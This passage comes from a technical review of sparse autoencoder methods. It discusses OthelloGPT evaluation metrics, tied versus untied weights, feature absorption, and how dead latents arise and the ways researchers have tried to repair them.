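Both of their measures use the F1 score, which combines precision and recall. Precision is the share of a latent's activations that are correct, and recall is the share of the feature's occurrences on which the latent is active:

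F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

Coverage takes each board feature g in a list G, finds the latent i that classifies it best, and averages the scores:

coverage = (1/|G|) × Σ_g max_i F1(i, g)

A latent counts as active if its activation exceeds a given fraction of its maximum, and the researchers use the fraction that gives the best result.

Board reconstruction uses all the latents together. For each latent, the researchers use 1,000 games to find every board feature that it indicates with a precision of at least 0.95. On another 1,000 games, they predict that a feature is present whenever at least one of its latents is active, then calculate the F1 score of the whole predicted board.

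Suppose four latents detect the same state of one square, each in a different quarter of the positions where it occurs, and are never active otherwise. Each has a precision of 1, a recall of 0.25 and an F1 score of 0.4, so this board feature adds only 0.4 to the coverage sum. Together they identify it every time, so board reconstruction is perfect for that square. Each latent's AUROC is 0.625, so the feature would have been missing from the 2024 count.

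The best scores on OthelloGPT show this kind of gap:

| | Coverage | Board reconstruction |
| --- | --- | --- |
| SAE on OthelloGPT | 0.52 | 0.95 |
| SAE on the same network with random weights | 0.27 | 0.08 |
| Linear probes | 0.99 | 0.99 |

Karvonen and colleagues attribute it to the many latents that reliably indicate a configuration of squares. So an SAE on layer 6 can contain nearly the whole board even though few of its latents match single squares. This strongly supports the explanation based on groups of squares, at least for well-trained SAEs. It doesn't show that the 1,024-latent SAE also contained the board, because the researcher didn't test its latents in combination. It also doesn't show which of the many differences between the two setups mattered most.

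The random-weight control makes the reconstruction score much more convincing. With thousands of latents to choose from, some might indicate a board feature by chance or from the latest move alone, but an SAE on the random network scored only 0.08. Coverage is harder to interpret, because the random network's score was more than half of the trained network's. One reason is that F1 can be well above zero for latents that carry no information. If a feature is present in 30% of positions, a latent that is always active has a precision of 0.3, a recall of 1 and an F1 score of 0.46, even though its AUROC is 0.5, the level expected by chance.

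### Why the scores can't be compared with 9 or 33

Coverage is an average of partial scores across the board features, so an SAE could reach 0.52 with only a mediocre latent for each one. A coverage of 0.52 therefore doesn't mean that the SAE captured 52% of the features, or that better SAEs raised the share from 5% to 52%.

The lists of features also differ. All nine latents in the first count detected empty squares, which Karvonen and colleagues don't score, so the same SAE would have had no feature above the AUROC cutoff on their list. The choice of squares can also change a score substantially. In the chess network, an SAE on the first layer, which contains very little information about the board, had a reconstruction score of 0.01. The score rose to 0.52 when the researchers also counted pieces still on their starting squares, because the position in the game's text is enough to predict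 most of the board early on.

Even the scale of the coverage score is uncertain. According to Cao and colleagues, who used the same evaluation suite, coverage adds up the scores of 128 Othello features but divides by 192, the number with empty squares included, so it can't exceed 0.667. If this applies to the published SAE coverage of 0.52, the average over the 128 features is 0.78. But the published coverage for linear probes is 0.99, which is above that limit, so the SAE and probe scores may not be on the same scale.

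### Later Othello studies

In *How GPT Learns Layer by Layer*, Du, Hong and colleagues (2025) trained SAEs on every layer of an OthelloGPT with ten seeds. They accepted latents with an AUROC above 0.7, a threshold that would have admitted the corner latent that failed the 2024 test at 0.86. For each seed, they took the 50 best latents and counted how often each square appeared among them. The resulting maps highlight corners and edges in the first layer and more central squares in layers 2 and 4. They present this as evidence of consistency, but adding up ten runs can produce a clear pattern even if the individual runs disagree. They did report variation between seeds in the latents that detect discs safe from being turned over, and they suggest that these latents may instead detect simpler features such as edges and corners.

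*Interpreting Othello-Playing Transformers via Sparse Dictionary Learning*, a thesis on 6×6 Othello, measured how many latents a simple rule about the game could describe, rather than how many listed features had a latent. With an F1 cutoff of 0.99, the share of latents described fell from 35.8% in layer 0 to 6.8% in layer 5. Some of the decline may come from the vocabulary available for the rules, which the thesis identifies as the main obstacle to explaining the remaining latents. It estimates that 13–20% of latents can't be adequately described with its hand-made game features. An incomplete list of features can make a tool look worse than it is, and the 180 single-square features may have had this effect in 2024.

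Cao and colleagues compared eight types of SAE on layer 5 of the original network, all with 8,192 latents. At default settings, L0 ranged from 32.5 to 1,808, so they chose SAEs with L0 between 184 and 260. Board reconstruction still ranged from 0.464 to 0.938. The comparison isn't entirely even, because five of the SAEs came from Karvonen and colleagues and were trained on unscaled activations, while the other three were trained on standardized ones. Matching L0 also moved some types away from their best settings. A low score for one of these SAEs is weak evidence that the network doesn't represent the board, since another SAE with the same width and similar sparsity recovered nearly all of it.

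## Tied and untied weights: what the choice changes

Untying the weights of the OthelloGPT SAE added about three board features, too few to distinguish from noise. The choice can matter much more than that, because it affects which mistakes an SAE can make. A tied encoder can't fully separate features whose directions overlap. Untying the weights removes that limit, but it also allows training to merge a general feature into the latent for a specific one.

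Researchers still use both tied and untied weights. According to *Broken Latents*, a post about SAEs in toy settings, tied weights fell out of favor after Anthropic stopped using them in 2023. But *Expander Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) builds on a TopK SAE with tied weights and compares it with a standard untied one. *Taming Polysemanticity in LLMs* (2025), a theoretical paper, also uses tied weights.

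### Crosstalk between similar features

Bricken, Templeton and colleagues (2023) made the case for untying in *Towards Monosemanticity*. They trained untied SAEs on a one-layer language model and found that the encoder differed from the decoder. When several latents had similar decoder directions, their encoder directions were further apart, as with three latents for different kinds of base64 strings (binary data written as text). They concluded that this separation prevents crosstalk, in which one feature produces a false reading in the latent for a similar feature.

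Suppose a network has two features with directions d1 = (1, 0) and d2 = (0.8, 0.6), and an SAE has exactly these decoder directions. Now encode an input that contains only the first feature, h = d1:

- A tied encoder without a bias gives readings of 1 and 0.8. The decoder returns (1.64, 0.48), for a squared error of 0.64.
- Untied encoder directions of (1, −4/3) and (0, 5/3) give readings of 1 and 0. The decoder returns d1 exactly.

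If both features are present, h is (1.8, 0.6). The tied encoder gives 1.8 for each latent, while the untied one correctly gives 1 for each.

Other parts of the SAE can only partly make up for tied weights. A bias of −0.8 would remove the false reading for d1, but it would also cut the correct reading from 1 to 0.2. When only one feature is present, TopK with k = 1 removes the false reading and leaves the correct one unchanged. It doesn't help when both are present, because each feature inflates the other's reading.

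Even with untied weights, a linear encoder cannot cancel every overlap when the dictionary has more directions than dimensions, so training has to prioritize reducing some overlaps over others. Bricken and colleagues describe the encoder as a one-step linear approximation to sparse coding algorithms, which search for the best combination of directions over many steps. Untied weights allow a closer approximation than tied weights do.

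Bricken and colleagues write that they had no rigorous ablation experiments for their changes to the standard autoencoder and relied on intuition and anecdotal evidence. Their observation shows that training makes use of separate weights, but not that the resulting latents are more accurate.

### Feature absorption

*A is for Absorption* (Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues, 2024) identifies feature absorption as one way untied weights can make latents less accurate. A latent that seems to track a general concept fails to activate on some examples of it, because latents for more specific concepts have come to include part of its direction.

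The main example is a latent in an SAE for layer 3 of Gemma-2-2B. It seemed to detect tokens that start with S (F1 score of 0.81), but it didn't activate on the token "short". A latent for the word "short" activated instead. Its decoder direction had a cosine of only 0.12 with a linear probe for "starts with S", about a fifth of the first latent's cosine. But it was about five times as active on "short" as the first latent was on the tokens it detected, so it added a similar amount of the "starts with S" direction.

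The researchers then tested whether the model used this component. They asked the model for the first letter of "short" and ablated each active latent in turn. Ablating the "short" latent had by far the largest effect. When they removed the probe's direction from that latent and ablated it again, the effect nearly disappeared.

This arrangement lowers the L1 penalty for the same reason that latents for whole lines of Othello discs do. Suppose a parent feature has the direction (1, 0), and a child feature has the direction (0, 1) and appears only with the parent. When both are present, an SAE with one latent for each feature has a penalty of 2, while a single latent with the decoder direction (1, 1)/√2 has a penalty of √2, or about 1.41. The parent latent then has to be inactive whenever the child is present. An untied encoder direction of (1, −1) makes this possible, since it gives 1 for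 the parent alone and 0 for both together.

Chanin and colleagues prove a more general version. They let δ run from 0 (no absorption) to 1 (full absorption), with a parent encoder direction of (1, −δ) and a child decoder direction of (δ, 1). Reconstruction is perfect at every δ, and the expected L1 penalty is

p_both × (2 − δ) + p_parent

where p_both is the probability that both features are present and p_parent the probability that the parent appears alone. If these are 5% and 20%, the penalty falls from 0.30 to 0.25 as δ goes from 0 to 1.

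Part of this saving comes from the child's decoder direction getting longer, which many SAEs don't allow. With decoder directions fixed at length 1, the penalty on an input with both features is 1 − δ + √(1 + δ²). This still falls from 2 to 1.41 as δ grows, so the conclusion holds, although the expected penalty falls only to 0.27. Longer training should not remove absorption, because the absorbed solution has the lower loss.

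Chanin and colleagues found absorption in every language-model SAE they tested, including hundreds of public ones. It was more common in wider and sparser SAEs. Their measure probably undercounts absorption, because it counts a case only when the general latent is completely inactive and one other latent has a dominant effect. The measure also doesn't work after layer 17 of Gemma-2-2B, where the model has already moved the spelling information to a later token.

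### Toy experiments with tied weights

*Toy Models of Feature Absorption in SAEs*, a follow-up post from the same project, tests whether tying the weights prevents the problem. The experimenters created four features at right angles to each other in 50 dimensions and trained an SAE with four latents on 100 million activations. When the features occurred independently, an untied SAE recovered all four.

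They then made one feature (the child), present in 5% of inputs, occur only with another (the parent), present in 25%. The untied SAE now absorbed the parent into the child's latent. When both features were present, the parent's latent was inactive and the child's latent had an activation of 1.42, close to the predicted √2.

Absorption was sometimes partial. When the parent feature's strength varied slightly, its latent activated at 0.20 on an input with both features at full strength, but not at all when the parent's strength fell to 0.75. In another test, the child appeared without the parent 5% of the time. The parent's latent still activated at 0.61 on inputs with both features, but quadrupling the L1 coefficient made it inactive.

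With tied weights, the SAE recovered all the features. If the parent latent's decoder direction is (1, 0), its encoder can't use (1, −1). The latent's value before the bias is added is then 1 whether or not the child is present, so no bias can make it inactive in only one of the two cases.

Tying also worked when the experimenters packed ten features into nine dimensions, with cosines of about 0.1 between the features, but reconstruction was no longer perfect. Crosstalk would cause this, and so would the stronger L1 penalty, whose coefficient was 1,000 times higher than in the first experiment.

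These experiments used an L1 penalty, and the protection from tying weights doesn't fully carry over to TopK, where a tied SAE can still favor absorption if k is too small. Consider a tied SAE with k = 1 and the absorbed dictionary, (1, 0) and (1, 1)/√2. When the parent feature occurs alone, the readings are 1 and 0.71, and TopK keeps the 1. When both features occur, the readings are 1 and 1.41, and TopK keeps the 1.41. Both reconstructions are perfect, while a dictionary with the true feature directions would lose one of the features whenever they occur together.

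Tying also failed when the SAE had too few latents. *Broken Latents* tested five latents on 20 features. When the features were independent, tied and untied SAEs both recovered the five that mattered most for reconstruction. The experimenters then made another feature the parent of two of those five. The tied latents for the two children each picked up part of the parent's direction and a negative part of the other child's. Nobody knows how many features a language model has, so a real SAE may well have too few latents. The experimenters also trained tied SAEs on Gemma-2-2B and still found patterns that looked like absorption, though they give no rates.

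Tied SAEs did better when there were more latents than features. Given four independent features and eight latents, an untied SAE learned a duplicate and a latent for two features that sometimes occurred together by chance. The tied SAE correctly learned each feature once and left the other four latents dead. *Broken Latents* attributes this advantage to a bias toward directions at right angles, since tied SAEs can reduce crosstalk only in this way. The bias helps when the true features are at right angles, as in most of these experiments, but it could distort features that overlap, such as d1 and d2 above.

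### What the encoder-decoder cosine can show

One way to settle the argument is to train an untied SAE on a language model and measure how far apart the encoder and decoder directions end up. *What Does a Sparse Autoencoder Feature Do?* (Liu and Deng, 2026) measured the cosine between them in two public collections. In Gemma Scope, Google DeepMind's collection of SAEs for Gemma 2 models, the average was about 0.8 on Gemma-2-9B but fell to about 0.55 in early layers. In Llama Scope, a collection for Llama-3.1-8B, the average was well below the Gemma values at every depth.

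So training does separate the two directions, but both arguments predict this. The table compares the examples above.

| | Canceling crosstalk | Absorbing a parent |
| --- | --- | --- |
| True features | (1, 0) and (0.8, 0.6) | (1, 0) and (0, 1) |
| Decoder directions | (1, 0) and (0.8, 0.6) | (1, 0) and (0.71, 0.71) |
| Encoder directions | (1, −1.33) and (0, 1.67) | (1, −1) and (0, 1.41) |
| Encoder-decoder cosine | 0.60 for both latents | 0.71 for both latents |
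| First latent when both features are present | 1 | 0 |

In both cases, each encoder direction is at right angles to the other latent's decoder direction. The absorbing encoder also cancels crosstalk, but between two directions that are similar only because training merged the parent into one of them. The weights don't show whether the network's own features overlap. The difference appears only in the last row, and checking it requires inputs that the researcher knows contain both features.

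A latent can mix several features even when the cosine similarity between its encoder and decoder directions is high. In *Broken Latents*, an SAE with a single latent learned a mixture of a parent feature and its two children. The untied version had nearly identical encoder and decoder directions, and the tied version learned almost the same mixture.

The cosine also depends on how the weights were initialized and how long training ran. *Stable and Steerable Sparse Autoencoders with Weight Regularization* uses tied initialization, as Gao and colleagues do, so every latent starts with a cosine of 1. If training stops early, the cosine may be high only because the weights haven't moved far. With independent random initialization, the cosine starts near zero, so after an early stop it may be low for the same reason.

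Liu and Deng suggest that a gap could also arise because detecting and writing are different tasks. They compared encoder directions with the vectors Llama-3.1-8B uses for input tokens, and decoder directions with those it uses to score output tokens. Encoder directions often matched coherent groups of input tokens in early layers, while decoder directions matched groups of output tokens in late ones. Gemma 2 uses the same vectors for both purposes, which might help explain its higher cosines. But the two collections differ in other ways, including the number of latents (16,384 for Gemma-2-9B and 32,768 for Llama), so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the language model.

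An average can also hide two distinct groups of latents. Brzozowski and Chung (2026), in *Aligned Training*, studied the alignment score, which is the dot product of a latent's encoder and decoder vectors and, unlike the cosine, depends on their lengths. In SAEs for three language models, many latents had scores near 1, but a substantial group had scores near 0. Bricken and colleagues had similarly found that the dot product helped to separate latents that activated on only about one token in ten million from the rest. Almost none of these rare latents were interpretable.

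Brzozowski and Chung suspect that latents with scores near or below 0 are artifacts of training. The score correlated at 0.65 with how closely a latent matched one in a larger SAE, but at only 0.32 with an automated interpretability rating. It therefore accounts for about 10% of the variation in the ratings, which makes it a weak guide to whether any particular latent makes sense. It also can't detect absorption, because all four latents in the table have a score of exactly 1.

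### Aligned training

Brzozowski and Chung turned the score into a training constraint. They motivate it with an SAE that has one latent and no biases. If it reconstructs an input perfectly, that input must be a multiple of the decoder direction, and the encoder returns the correct multiple only if the alignment score is 1. (With a negative encoder bias, the score would have to be higher.) Aligned training fixes the score at 1 for every latent by computing each encoder direction e from its decoder direction d and a freely trained vector a:

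e = a + ((1 − a · d) / ‖d‖²) × d

The formula adds enough of d to make the dot product 1. For d = (1, 0) and a = (0.5, −4/3), the dot product is 0.5, so the formula adds 0.5 × (1, 0) and returns (1, −4/3). This is the encoder direction that canceled crosstalk in the first example. With decoder directions of length 1, tied weights also give a dot product of 1, but they force the part of the encoder perpendicular to d, here the −4/3, to be zero. Aligned training leaves that part free, so it can still cancel crosstalk and can also still produce absorption.

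Brzozowski and Chung trained ReLU, TopK and BatchTopK SAEs on layer 8 of Pythia 160M and layer 12 of Gemma-2-2B. They used 50 million tokens and dictionaries of about 4,000, 16,000 and 65,000 latents. For the ReLU SAEs, they tried four strengths of the sparsity penalty and compared methods at similar L0.

They tested full weight tying on both models with the middle dictionary size. It reduced the number of dead latents but worsened reconstruction, which fits the crosstalk argument. Aligned training improved both dead latents and reconstruction. In the smallest dictionaries, about 20% of the latents in standard ReLU SAEs were dead, and aligned training brought this close to zero without any of the usual repairs for dead latents. For ReLU SAEs, the reconstruction advantage held at every dictionary size and penalty strength they tried. It also held with ten times the data, in a 500-million-token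 run on Gemma.

A low number of dead latents isn't always a good sign, since four latents in the toy SAE were correctly dead. It is more convincing alongside better reconstruction, but neither measure shows whether the latents match real features. Brzozowski and Chung therefore also trained a classifier that relied partly on a misleading cue, such as gender when predicting a profession, and measured how well ablating a few latents removed the cue. On Pythia, aligned SAEs did better at every sparsity level. On Gemma, standard SAEs did slightly better up to an L0 of about 110, and aligned SAEs did better above it, by a growing margin. They explain this by saying that alignment helps more when an SAE has to be selective, but a higher L0 means that more latents are active, so the Gemma result suggests the opposite.

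Aligned training also made SAEs with different seeds more alike. Brzozowski and Chung measured this by the average best-match cosine between decoder directions. On Gemma, with about 65,000 latents and k = 20, aligned TopK SAEs were more similar across seeds than standard ones throughout training, and the gap opened early and widened. They argue that an early gap rules out an effect of the starting weights, but a difference in starting weights could also produce an early gap. The widening is better evidence against such an effect.

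Part of the gain may come from having fewer dead latents. The average includes dead latents, whose decoder directions stop changing under the reconstruction loss and so may stay close to their random starting points. If 20% of the latents were dead and had a best cosine of 0.1, while the rest had 0.8, the average would be 0.66. Reviving the dead latents could raise it to 0.8 without making the others any more reproducible. Repeating the comparison with only the active latents would separate the two effects.

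### What to rerun before relying on either choice

A study whose claim depends on whether the weights are tied should train both versions on the same activations, with several seeds each, and repeat the analysis behind the claim on both. Comparing reconstruction isn't enough, because it can be perfect even when absorption occurs. The two versions should also have similar L0. One reader of the toy-model post warned that tied SAEs are much less sparse on real problems, so using the same penalty for both could confuse the effect of tying with that of sparsity. Both versions should train until the encoder-decoder cosine similarities stop changing.

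If the finding appears only in one version, the next test depends on the claim:

- **A concept is absent because its latent is inactive.** The researcher needs labeled examples of the concept, or a probe for it, to find inputs that the latent misses. Ablating the other active latents on those inputs, with and without the probe's direction, shows whether one of them has absorbed the concept.
- **Two similar latents represent separate features.** The researcher should test inputs that contain each feature without the other. Where this is impossible, as with the word "short" and its first letter, activations alone can't show whether the specific latent has absorbed the general feature.
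- **A tied latent responds to two different things.** Training a wider SAE shows whether the latent was a mixture caused by too few latents. In *Broken Latents*, mixed latents had four peaks in their distribution of activations, while clean ones had a single peak. Crosstalk can add peaks too, so an untied run is also necessary.

Readers of the toy-model post suggested an easier way to find latents worth checking, by comparing the inputs that score highest on a latent's encoder direction with those that score highest on its decoder direction. Large differences could indicate absorption, but successfully canceling crosstalk would also cause them. The constraint in aligned training allows both absorption and crosstalk cancellation, so SAEs trained this way need the labeled-example test as much as ordinary untied SAEs do.

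## Dead latents and the faults in their repair

Brzozowski and Chung judged aligned training partly by how few latents it left dead. Researchers often treat a low count as a sign that training went well, but the count depends on how they measure it, and some methods for lowering it have had faults.

### How a latent dies

Suppose a latent has the encoder direction e and the bias b. Its pre-activation, the value before the activation function, is

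p = e · h + b

If p is negative, ReLU sets the latent's activation to zero. A tiny change to e or b leaves it at zero and doesn't change the loss, so the encoder gets no gradient. The decoder direction gets none either, because the SAE multiplies it by zero. If this happens on every input, gradient updates to the latent's own weights can't revive it. For example, a latent with the encoder direction (−0.6, −0.8) and a bias of −0.2 is dead if the network's activations are never negative, since p can't rise above −0.2.

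With TopK, a latent can also die while its pre-activation is positive. Suppose k = 1, two latents have the encoder directions (1, 0) and (0, 1), and the inputs are (3, 1), (5, 4) and (2, 1). The second latent's pre-activations are 1, 4 and 1, but the first latent's are 3, 5 and 2, so TopK sets the second latent to zero on every input.

Simon, Adams and Zou (2026), in *On the Relationship Between Activation Outliers and Feature Death in Sparse Autoencoders*, call these cases dead-by-ReLU and dead-by-TopK. A dead-by-TopK latent can revive when the activations of other latents shrink. A dead-by-ReLU latent revives only if a shared parameter changes, usually the decoder bias, which many SAEs subtract from the input before encoding it.

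*Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review, lists three common causes of dead latents: poor starting weights, a sparsity penalty that is too strong early in training, and other latents that already cover the common patterns. The problem grows with dictionary size. Gao and colleagues found up to 90% dead latents without countermeasures, and they cite an SAE with 34 million latents of which only 12 million were alive.

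### Why the count depends on the window

Nobody can test a latent on every possible input, so researchers count it as dead if it doesn't activate within some window of data. If a latent activates on a fraction f of tokens, independently of one another, the chance that it never activates in N tokens is

(1 − f)^N ≈ e^(−fN)

Suppose a latent correctly detects a word that appears once in 5 million tokens. The table gives the chance of counting the latent as dead.

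| Window | Chance of counting the latent as dead |
| --- | --- |
| 1 million tokens | 82% |
| 2 million tokens | 67% |
| 10 million tokens | 14% |
| 100 million tokens | Almost zero |

Researchers have used all four of these windows. The real chances are probably higher, because a rare word tends to appear several times in one document and then not again for a long time.

*SynthSAEBench* (2026), a benchmark that tests SAEs on synthetic data, counted a latent as dead if it didn't activate within a window of 1 million samples. At an L0 of 15, the number of dead latents rose even though the training included a repair for them. But these latents still activated occasionally, at intervals much longer than the window. The paper interprets them as a sign that training had settled in a poor solution, so they were probably not useful.

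Some researchers instead count a latent as dead if it activates less often than a chosen cutoff. *Understanding AI from the Inside* gives 0.01% of inputs as an example and advises adapting the cutoff to the case. In one SAE from Anthropic's first SAE paper, published in 2023, the latents formed two clusters, one centered near 1 activation in 100,000 tokens and the other near 1 in 10 million. In the higher-frequency clusters, almost all latents were interpretable, but a cutoff of 0.01%, or 1 in 10,000, would have counted most of them as dead.

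The number of dead latents also depends on the choice of text and k. *Explanations that Transfer* (2026) applies TopK SAEs to embeddings, the vectors a search system uses to compare texts, and counts a latent as dead if it never activates on the medical texts and queries used for training. For Gemini embeddings, 29% of latents were dead at k = 64, 14% at k = 128 and 4% at k = 256. A latent for a topic outside medicine would count as dead here even if it worked on other texts.

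### Nanda's replication and the ultra-rare latents

The main SAE in Anthropic's 2023 paper was trained on a one-layer language model and had 4,096 latents. Of these, 168 (4%) never activated on 100 million examples, and another 292 (7%) activated on fewer than one example in a million. The team set both groups aside and found most of the others interpretable.

Neel Nanda, an outside researcher, reproduced the core result on a different one-layer model. Of the first eight ordinary latents he examined, six seemed interpretable. He found no dead latents, but about 60% of the latents were ultra-rare. Removing all of the ultra-rare latents lowered his reconstruction score only from 92% to 91%.

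The 60% and the 7% aren't directly comparable, because Nanda's cutoff was 1 in 10,000 tokens and Anthropic's was 1 in a million. Late in training, most of Nanda's rare latents activated on between 1 in 30,000 and 1 in 10,000 tokens, so Anthropic's cutoff would not have counted them. Nanda also used a simpler method of resetting dead latents and suggested this might explain the difference.

The ultra-rare latents had nearly the same encoder direction. For 97.5% of them, the cosine similarity with their average direction was above 0.95, and on one input 95% of them activated together. Their decoder directions had no such pattern. Nanda trained another SAE with a new seed, and its average encoder direction had a cosine similarity of 0.96 with the first. He took this as evidence that the direction reflected something real about the language model, but he couldn't find a meaning for it.

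Anthropic proposed an explanation in its February 2024 *Circuits Updates*, part of a series of informal research notes. Some of the language model's neurons are only weakly active on all inputs. Because the SAE subtracts its decoder bias before encoding, each of these neurons gives the encoder a nearly constant value. If that value is −0.2, an encoder weight of 2 adds −0.4 to the pre-activation on every input, just as a more negative bias would.

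The L1 penalty pushes a latent's activation down whenever it is active. A latent with a useful decoder direction also gets gradients that push its activation up, because it improves the reconstruction. A latent without one is only pushed down. Training lowers its bias, increases its weights on the weakly active neurons and shrinks its other weights toward zero. This leaves the direction that Nanda found. Useful latents have similar weights on the weakly active neurons, but also large weights on others.

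So the shared direction depended on the language model, but it wasn't a concept the model represented. Retraining with a new seed couldn't reveal this, because the same weakly active neurons and the same penalty produced the same direction again.

Longer training didn't clearly fix the problem either. Anthropic found that more training steps turned more of the ultra-rare latents into dead ones, which raises the dead count without changing the number of useful latents. In Nanda's run, the rare latents instead became more frequent late in training.

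### Resampling

Anthropic's 2023 paper dealt with dead latents by resampling, which means giving them new weights during training:

1. After 25,000, 50,000, 75,000 and 100,000 steps, find every latent that hasn't activated in the last 12,500 steps, or about 100 million activation vectors.
2. Measure the SAE's loss on 819,200 inputs and draw one input for each dead latent, with a probability proportional to the square of the loss. An input with three times the loss is nine times as likely to be drawn.
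3. Scale that input to length 1 and make it the latent's decoder direction.
4. Point the encoder in the same direction, with a fifth of the average encoder length of the live latents, and set the bias to zero.
5. Clear the optimizer's stored information about the replaced weights.

Each reset latent starts out responding weakly to inputs that the SAE reconstructs badly. But the resets caused sudden jumps in the loss, and resetting too often made training diverge. The resets also stopped after the first 100,000 of the million training steps, so they couldn't revive latents that died later. Resampling can also falsely raise the measured agreement between dictionaries, a problem covered in the section on training length.

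Nanda's code had a different weakness. It reset latents that activated on fewer than 1 in 100,000 tokens. After about 1.6 billion tokens, the ultra-rare latents began to exceed this cutoff, so the code stopped resetting them even though they still formed a separate cluster.

### Ghost gradients and their bug

In January 2024, Anthropic introduced a replacement called ghost gradients in Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2024). Very large SAEs could still have more than half of their latents dead with resampling. Ghost gradients add a term to the loss that trains the dead latents to reconstruct whatever the live ones miss:

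1. Compute the residual r = h − ĥ, the part of the input that the SAE failed to rebuild.
2. Encode the input again with only the dead latents, replacing ReLU with the exponential function, and decode the result. A latent counts as dead here after 2 million tokens without activating.
3. Scale this output to half the length of r.
4. Compute the squared error between the scaled output and r.
5. Rescale that error to the size of the ordinary reconstruction loss and add it to the total.

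The exponential function makes this work for negative pre-activations. At p = −3, ReLU's value and slope are both zero, while the exponential function's are both about 0.05. The dead latent therefore gets a gradient, which tends to raise its pre-activation and turn its decoder direction toward the residual. Anthropic reported very few dead latents, often none, and results at least as good as with resampling for the same number of live latents. The method roughly doubled the computation needed for the SAE.

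A month later, Anthropic disclosed a bug in its code, which had marked every latent as dead for an initial stretch of training and so applied the extra loss to all of them. Earlier runs with this code had therefore tested something different from the published method. Fixing the bug made the ordinary training loss worse, so part of the earlier gain in that loss had come from the bug. Anthropic also reported that ghost gradients had been a big improvement on one-layer models but made little difference in initial experiments on larger ones.

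Google DeepMind's interpretability team tried to replicate the method and found it did worse than resampling. They made it competitive by multiplying the extra loss by the share of latents that were dead. Without this change, step 5 gives the extra loss the same weight whether 1% or 50% of the latents are dead, so a few dead latents can affect training as much as thousands. Even with the change, the team saw no compelling reason to stop using resampling.

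Anthropic's March 2024 *Circuits Updates* withdrew the recommendation. After the team fixed bugs and made other changes to its training, several earlier improvements, including ghost gradients, no longer helped meaningfully. The original comparison may have been correct for the old training code, but the benefit depended on problems that the team later solved in other ways.

The new recipe appeared in April, in Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2024). Fewer than 1% of latents were dead at the end of training, with a window of 10 million samples and neither resampling nor ghost gradients. Three of the changes bear on how latents die:

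- The encoder started as a copy of the decoder, so each latent initially responded to the direction it wrote.
- The sparsity penalty rose from zero to its full strength over the first 5% of training, which gave latents some time to find a use.
- The encoder no longer subtracted the decoder bias, which removed the constant input behind Nanda's shared direction.

The team considered another change the most important for lowering the loss. It let decoder directions have any length and multiplied each latent's penalty by the length of its direction. But they didn't test every change separately, so it's unclear which ones kept the latents alive.

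### The auxiliary loss

Gao and colleagues also started the encoder as a copy of the decoder, and they added an auxiliary loss, often called AuxK. Like ghost gradients, it trains dead latents on the residual, but it uses only the dead latents with the largest pre-activations:

loss = ‖h − ĥ‖² + α‖r − r̂‖²

Here r̂ is the reconstruction of r from those latents, and α sets the weight of the extra term. The paper's largest SAE had 16 million latents, and with both measures only 7% of them were dead. That is still more than a million, but far below the 90% observed without countermeasures. Tying the weights for the whole run also reduces dead latents, but it makes reconstruction worse.

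The auxiliary loss has worked in other settings. In *Explanations that Transfer*, it cut the share of dead latents for Gemini embeddings from 29% to 0.4% at k = 64 and from 14% to 2% at k = 128. The k = 64 result is imprecise, since the average of 38 dead latents over three seeds has a 95% margin of 116.

Reviving dead latents can also be slow. *Towards mechanistic understanding in a data-driven weather model* (2025) found that SAEs with a low k took much longer to do it, especially when the dictionary was large, and some never did. Its plot of reconstruction against sparsity leaves out every run in which fewer than 90% of latents were ever alive at once, so it doesn't show the settings where the repair failed.

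Anthropic later returned to giving inactive latents a gradient, using a simpler method described in *Circuits Updates* (2025). The method adds a very small penalty whenever a latent's pre-activation is below its threshold. It also sets the starting biases so that about 10,000 latents are active on each input, so in an SAE with a million latents, each one starts out active on about 1% of inputs. The team found the penalty extremely helpful against dead latents and believed the starting biases were also important.

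### Networks where most latents still die

Even with these repairs, the same SAE design can work well on one network and fail on another. Simon and colleagues trained SAEs with identical settings and found almost no dead latents for GPT-2 but 72% for AlphaFold3, which predicts protein structure. Most of the latents were dead before training started.

They trace this to dimensions of the activation vector that are large and nearly constant. If μ is the average activation, a latent's pre-activation before training, when its biases are zero, is

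p = e · μ + e · (h − μ)

The first term is the same for every input. If one dimension is always about 1,000 and the others vary by about 1, an encoder weight of −0.01 on the large dimension contributes about −10. The rest of the input can rarely outweigh that, so the latent is dead. A weight of +0.01 makes the latent active on almost every input.

Simon and colleagues measure the severity with γ, the length of μ divided by the length of the vector of standard deviations. For random starting weights, they derive the share of latents that are dead by ReLU:

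share = Φ(−C/γ)

Φ is the cumulative normal distribution, and C depends on how many inputs the researcher checks. C is about 4.26 for 100,000 inputs and 5.61 for 100 million. At γ = 5, the formula gives 20% dead latents with 100,000 inputs and 13% with 100 million, so the result again depends on the window. At γ = 15, roughly the value for AlphaFold3, it gives 39% with 100,000 inputs. TopK leaves many more latents dead, because the latents most closely aligned with μ take nearly all of the k active places. With k = 64 and 8,192 latents, a similar formula gives 98% dead.

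Real networks broadly follow this pattern. Across 454 combinations of models and layers, the rank correlation between γ and the share of latents that were dead before training was 0.82 for dead-by-ReLU and 0.89 for dead-by-TopK.

Training revives some of these latents. On synthetic data with γ = 20, latents that were dead because of TopK revived within about 200,000 steps. Those that were dead because of ReLU could revive only after the decoder bias learned μ, which takes longer when μ is large. At γ = 30 and above, 75–90% of latents were still dead after 2 million steps. The auxiliary loss doesn't solve this, because it applies ReLU to the dead latents and so gives no gradient to those with negative pre-activations. It mainly prevents other latents from dying during training.

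Setting the decoder bias to the average activation before training removes the constant term. On a middle layer of the protein model ESM3, about 75% of latents were dead after ordinary training and 25% after training with the auxiliary loss, but almost none were dead with the corrected bias. The live latents were also more useful. An SAE with 2,048 latents and the corrected bias captured 100 of 187 known biological concepts, while an uncorrected SAE four times as large captured 73.

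The correction failed on Evo1, a model of DNA, where about 58% of latents were still dead after training. Four directions out of 4,096 contained 99% of the variance in its activations, so latents that didn't align with them were almost never among the k largest. Rescaling the activations to have equal variance in every direction kept these latents from dying.

Chaudhry, Yano and Monod (2026), in *Feature Starvation as Geometric Instability in Sparse Autoencoders*, offer another explanation, which they call feature starvation. When many dictionary directions are similar, a small change in the input can change which latents give the best sparse code. A single-layer encoder can't follow these jumps, so some latents never activate. The proposed remedy gives each latent its own L1 weight and adds a penalty on squared activations, which favors sharing activity among similar latents.

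They compared this method with TopK on layer 16 of Llama 3.1 8B, using 131,072 latents and about 400 million tokens:

| Target L0 | Dead, TopK | Dead, new method | Explained variance, TopK | Explained variance, new method |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 32 | 88% | 55% | 0.51 | 0.20 |
| 64 | 80% | 45% | 0.58 | 0.40 |
| 128 | 80% | 39% | 0.66 | 0.47 |

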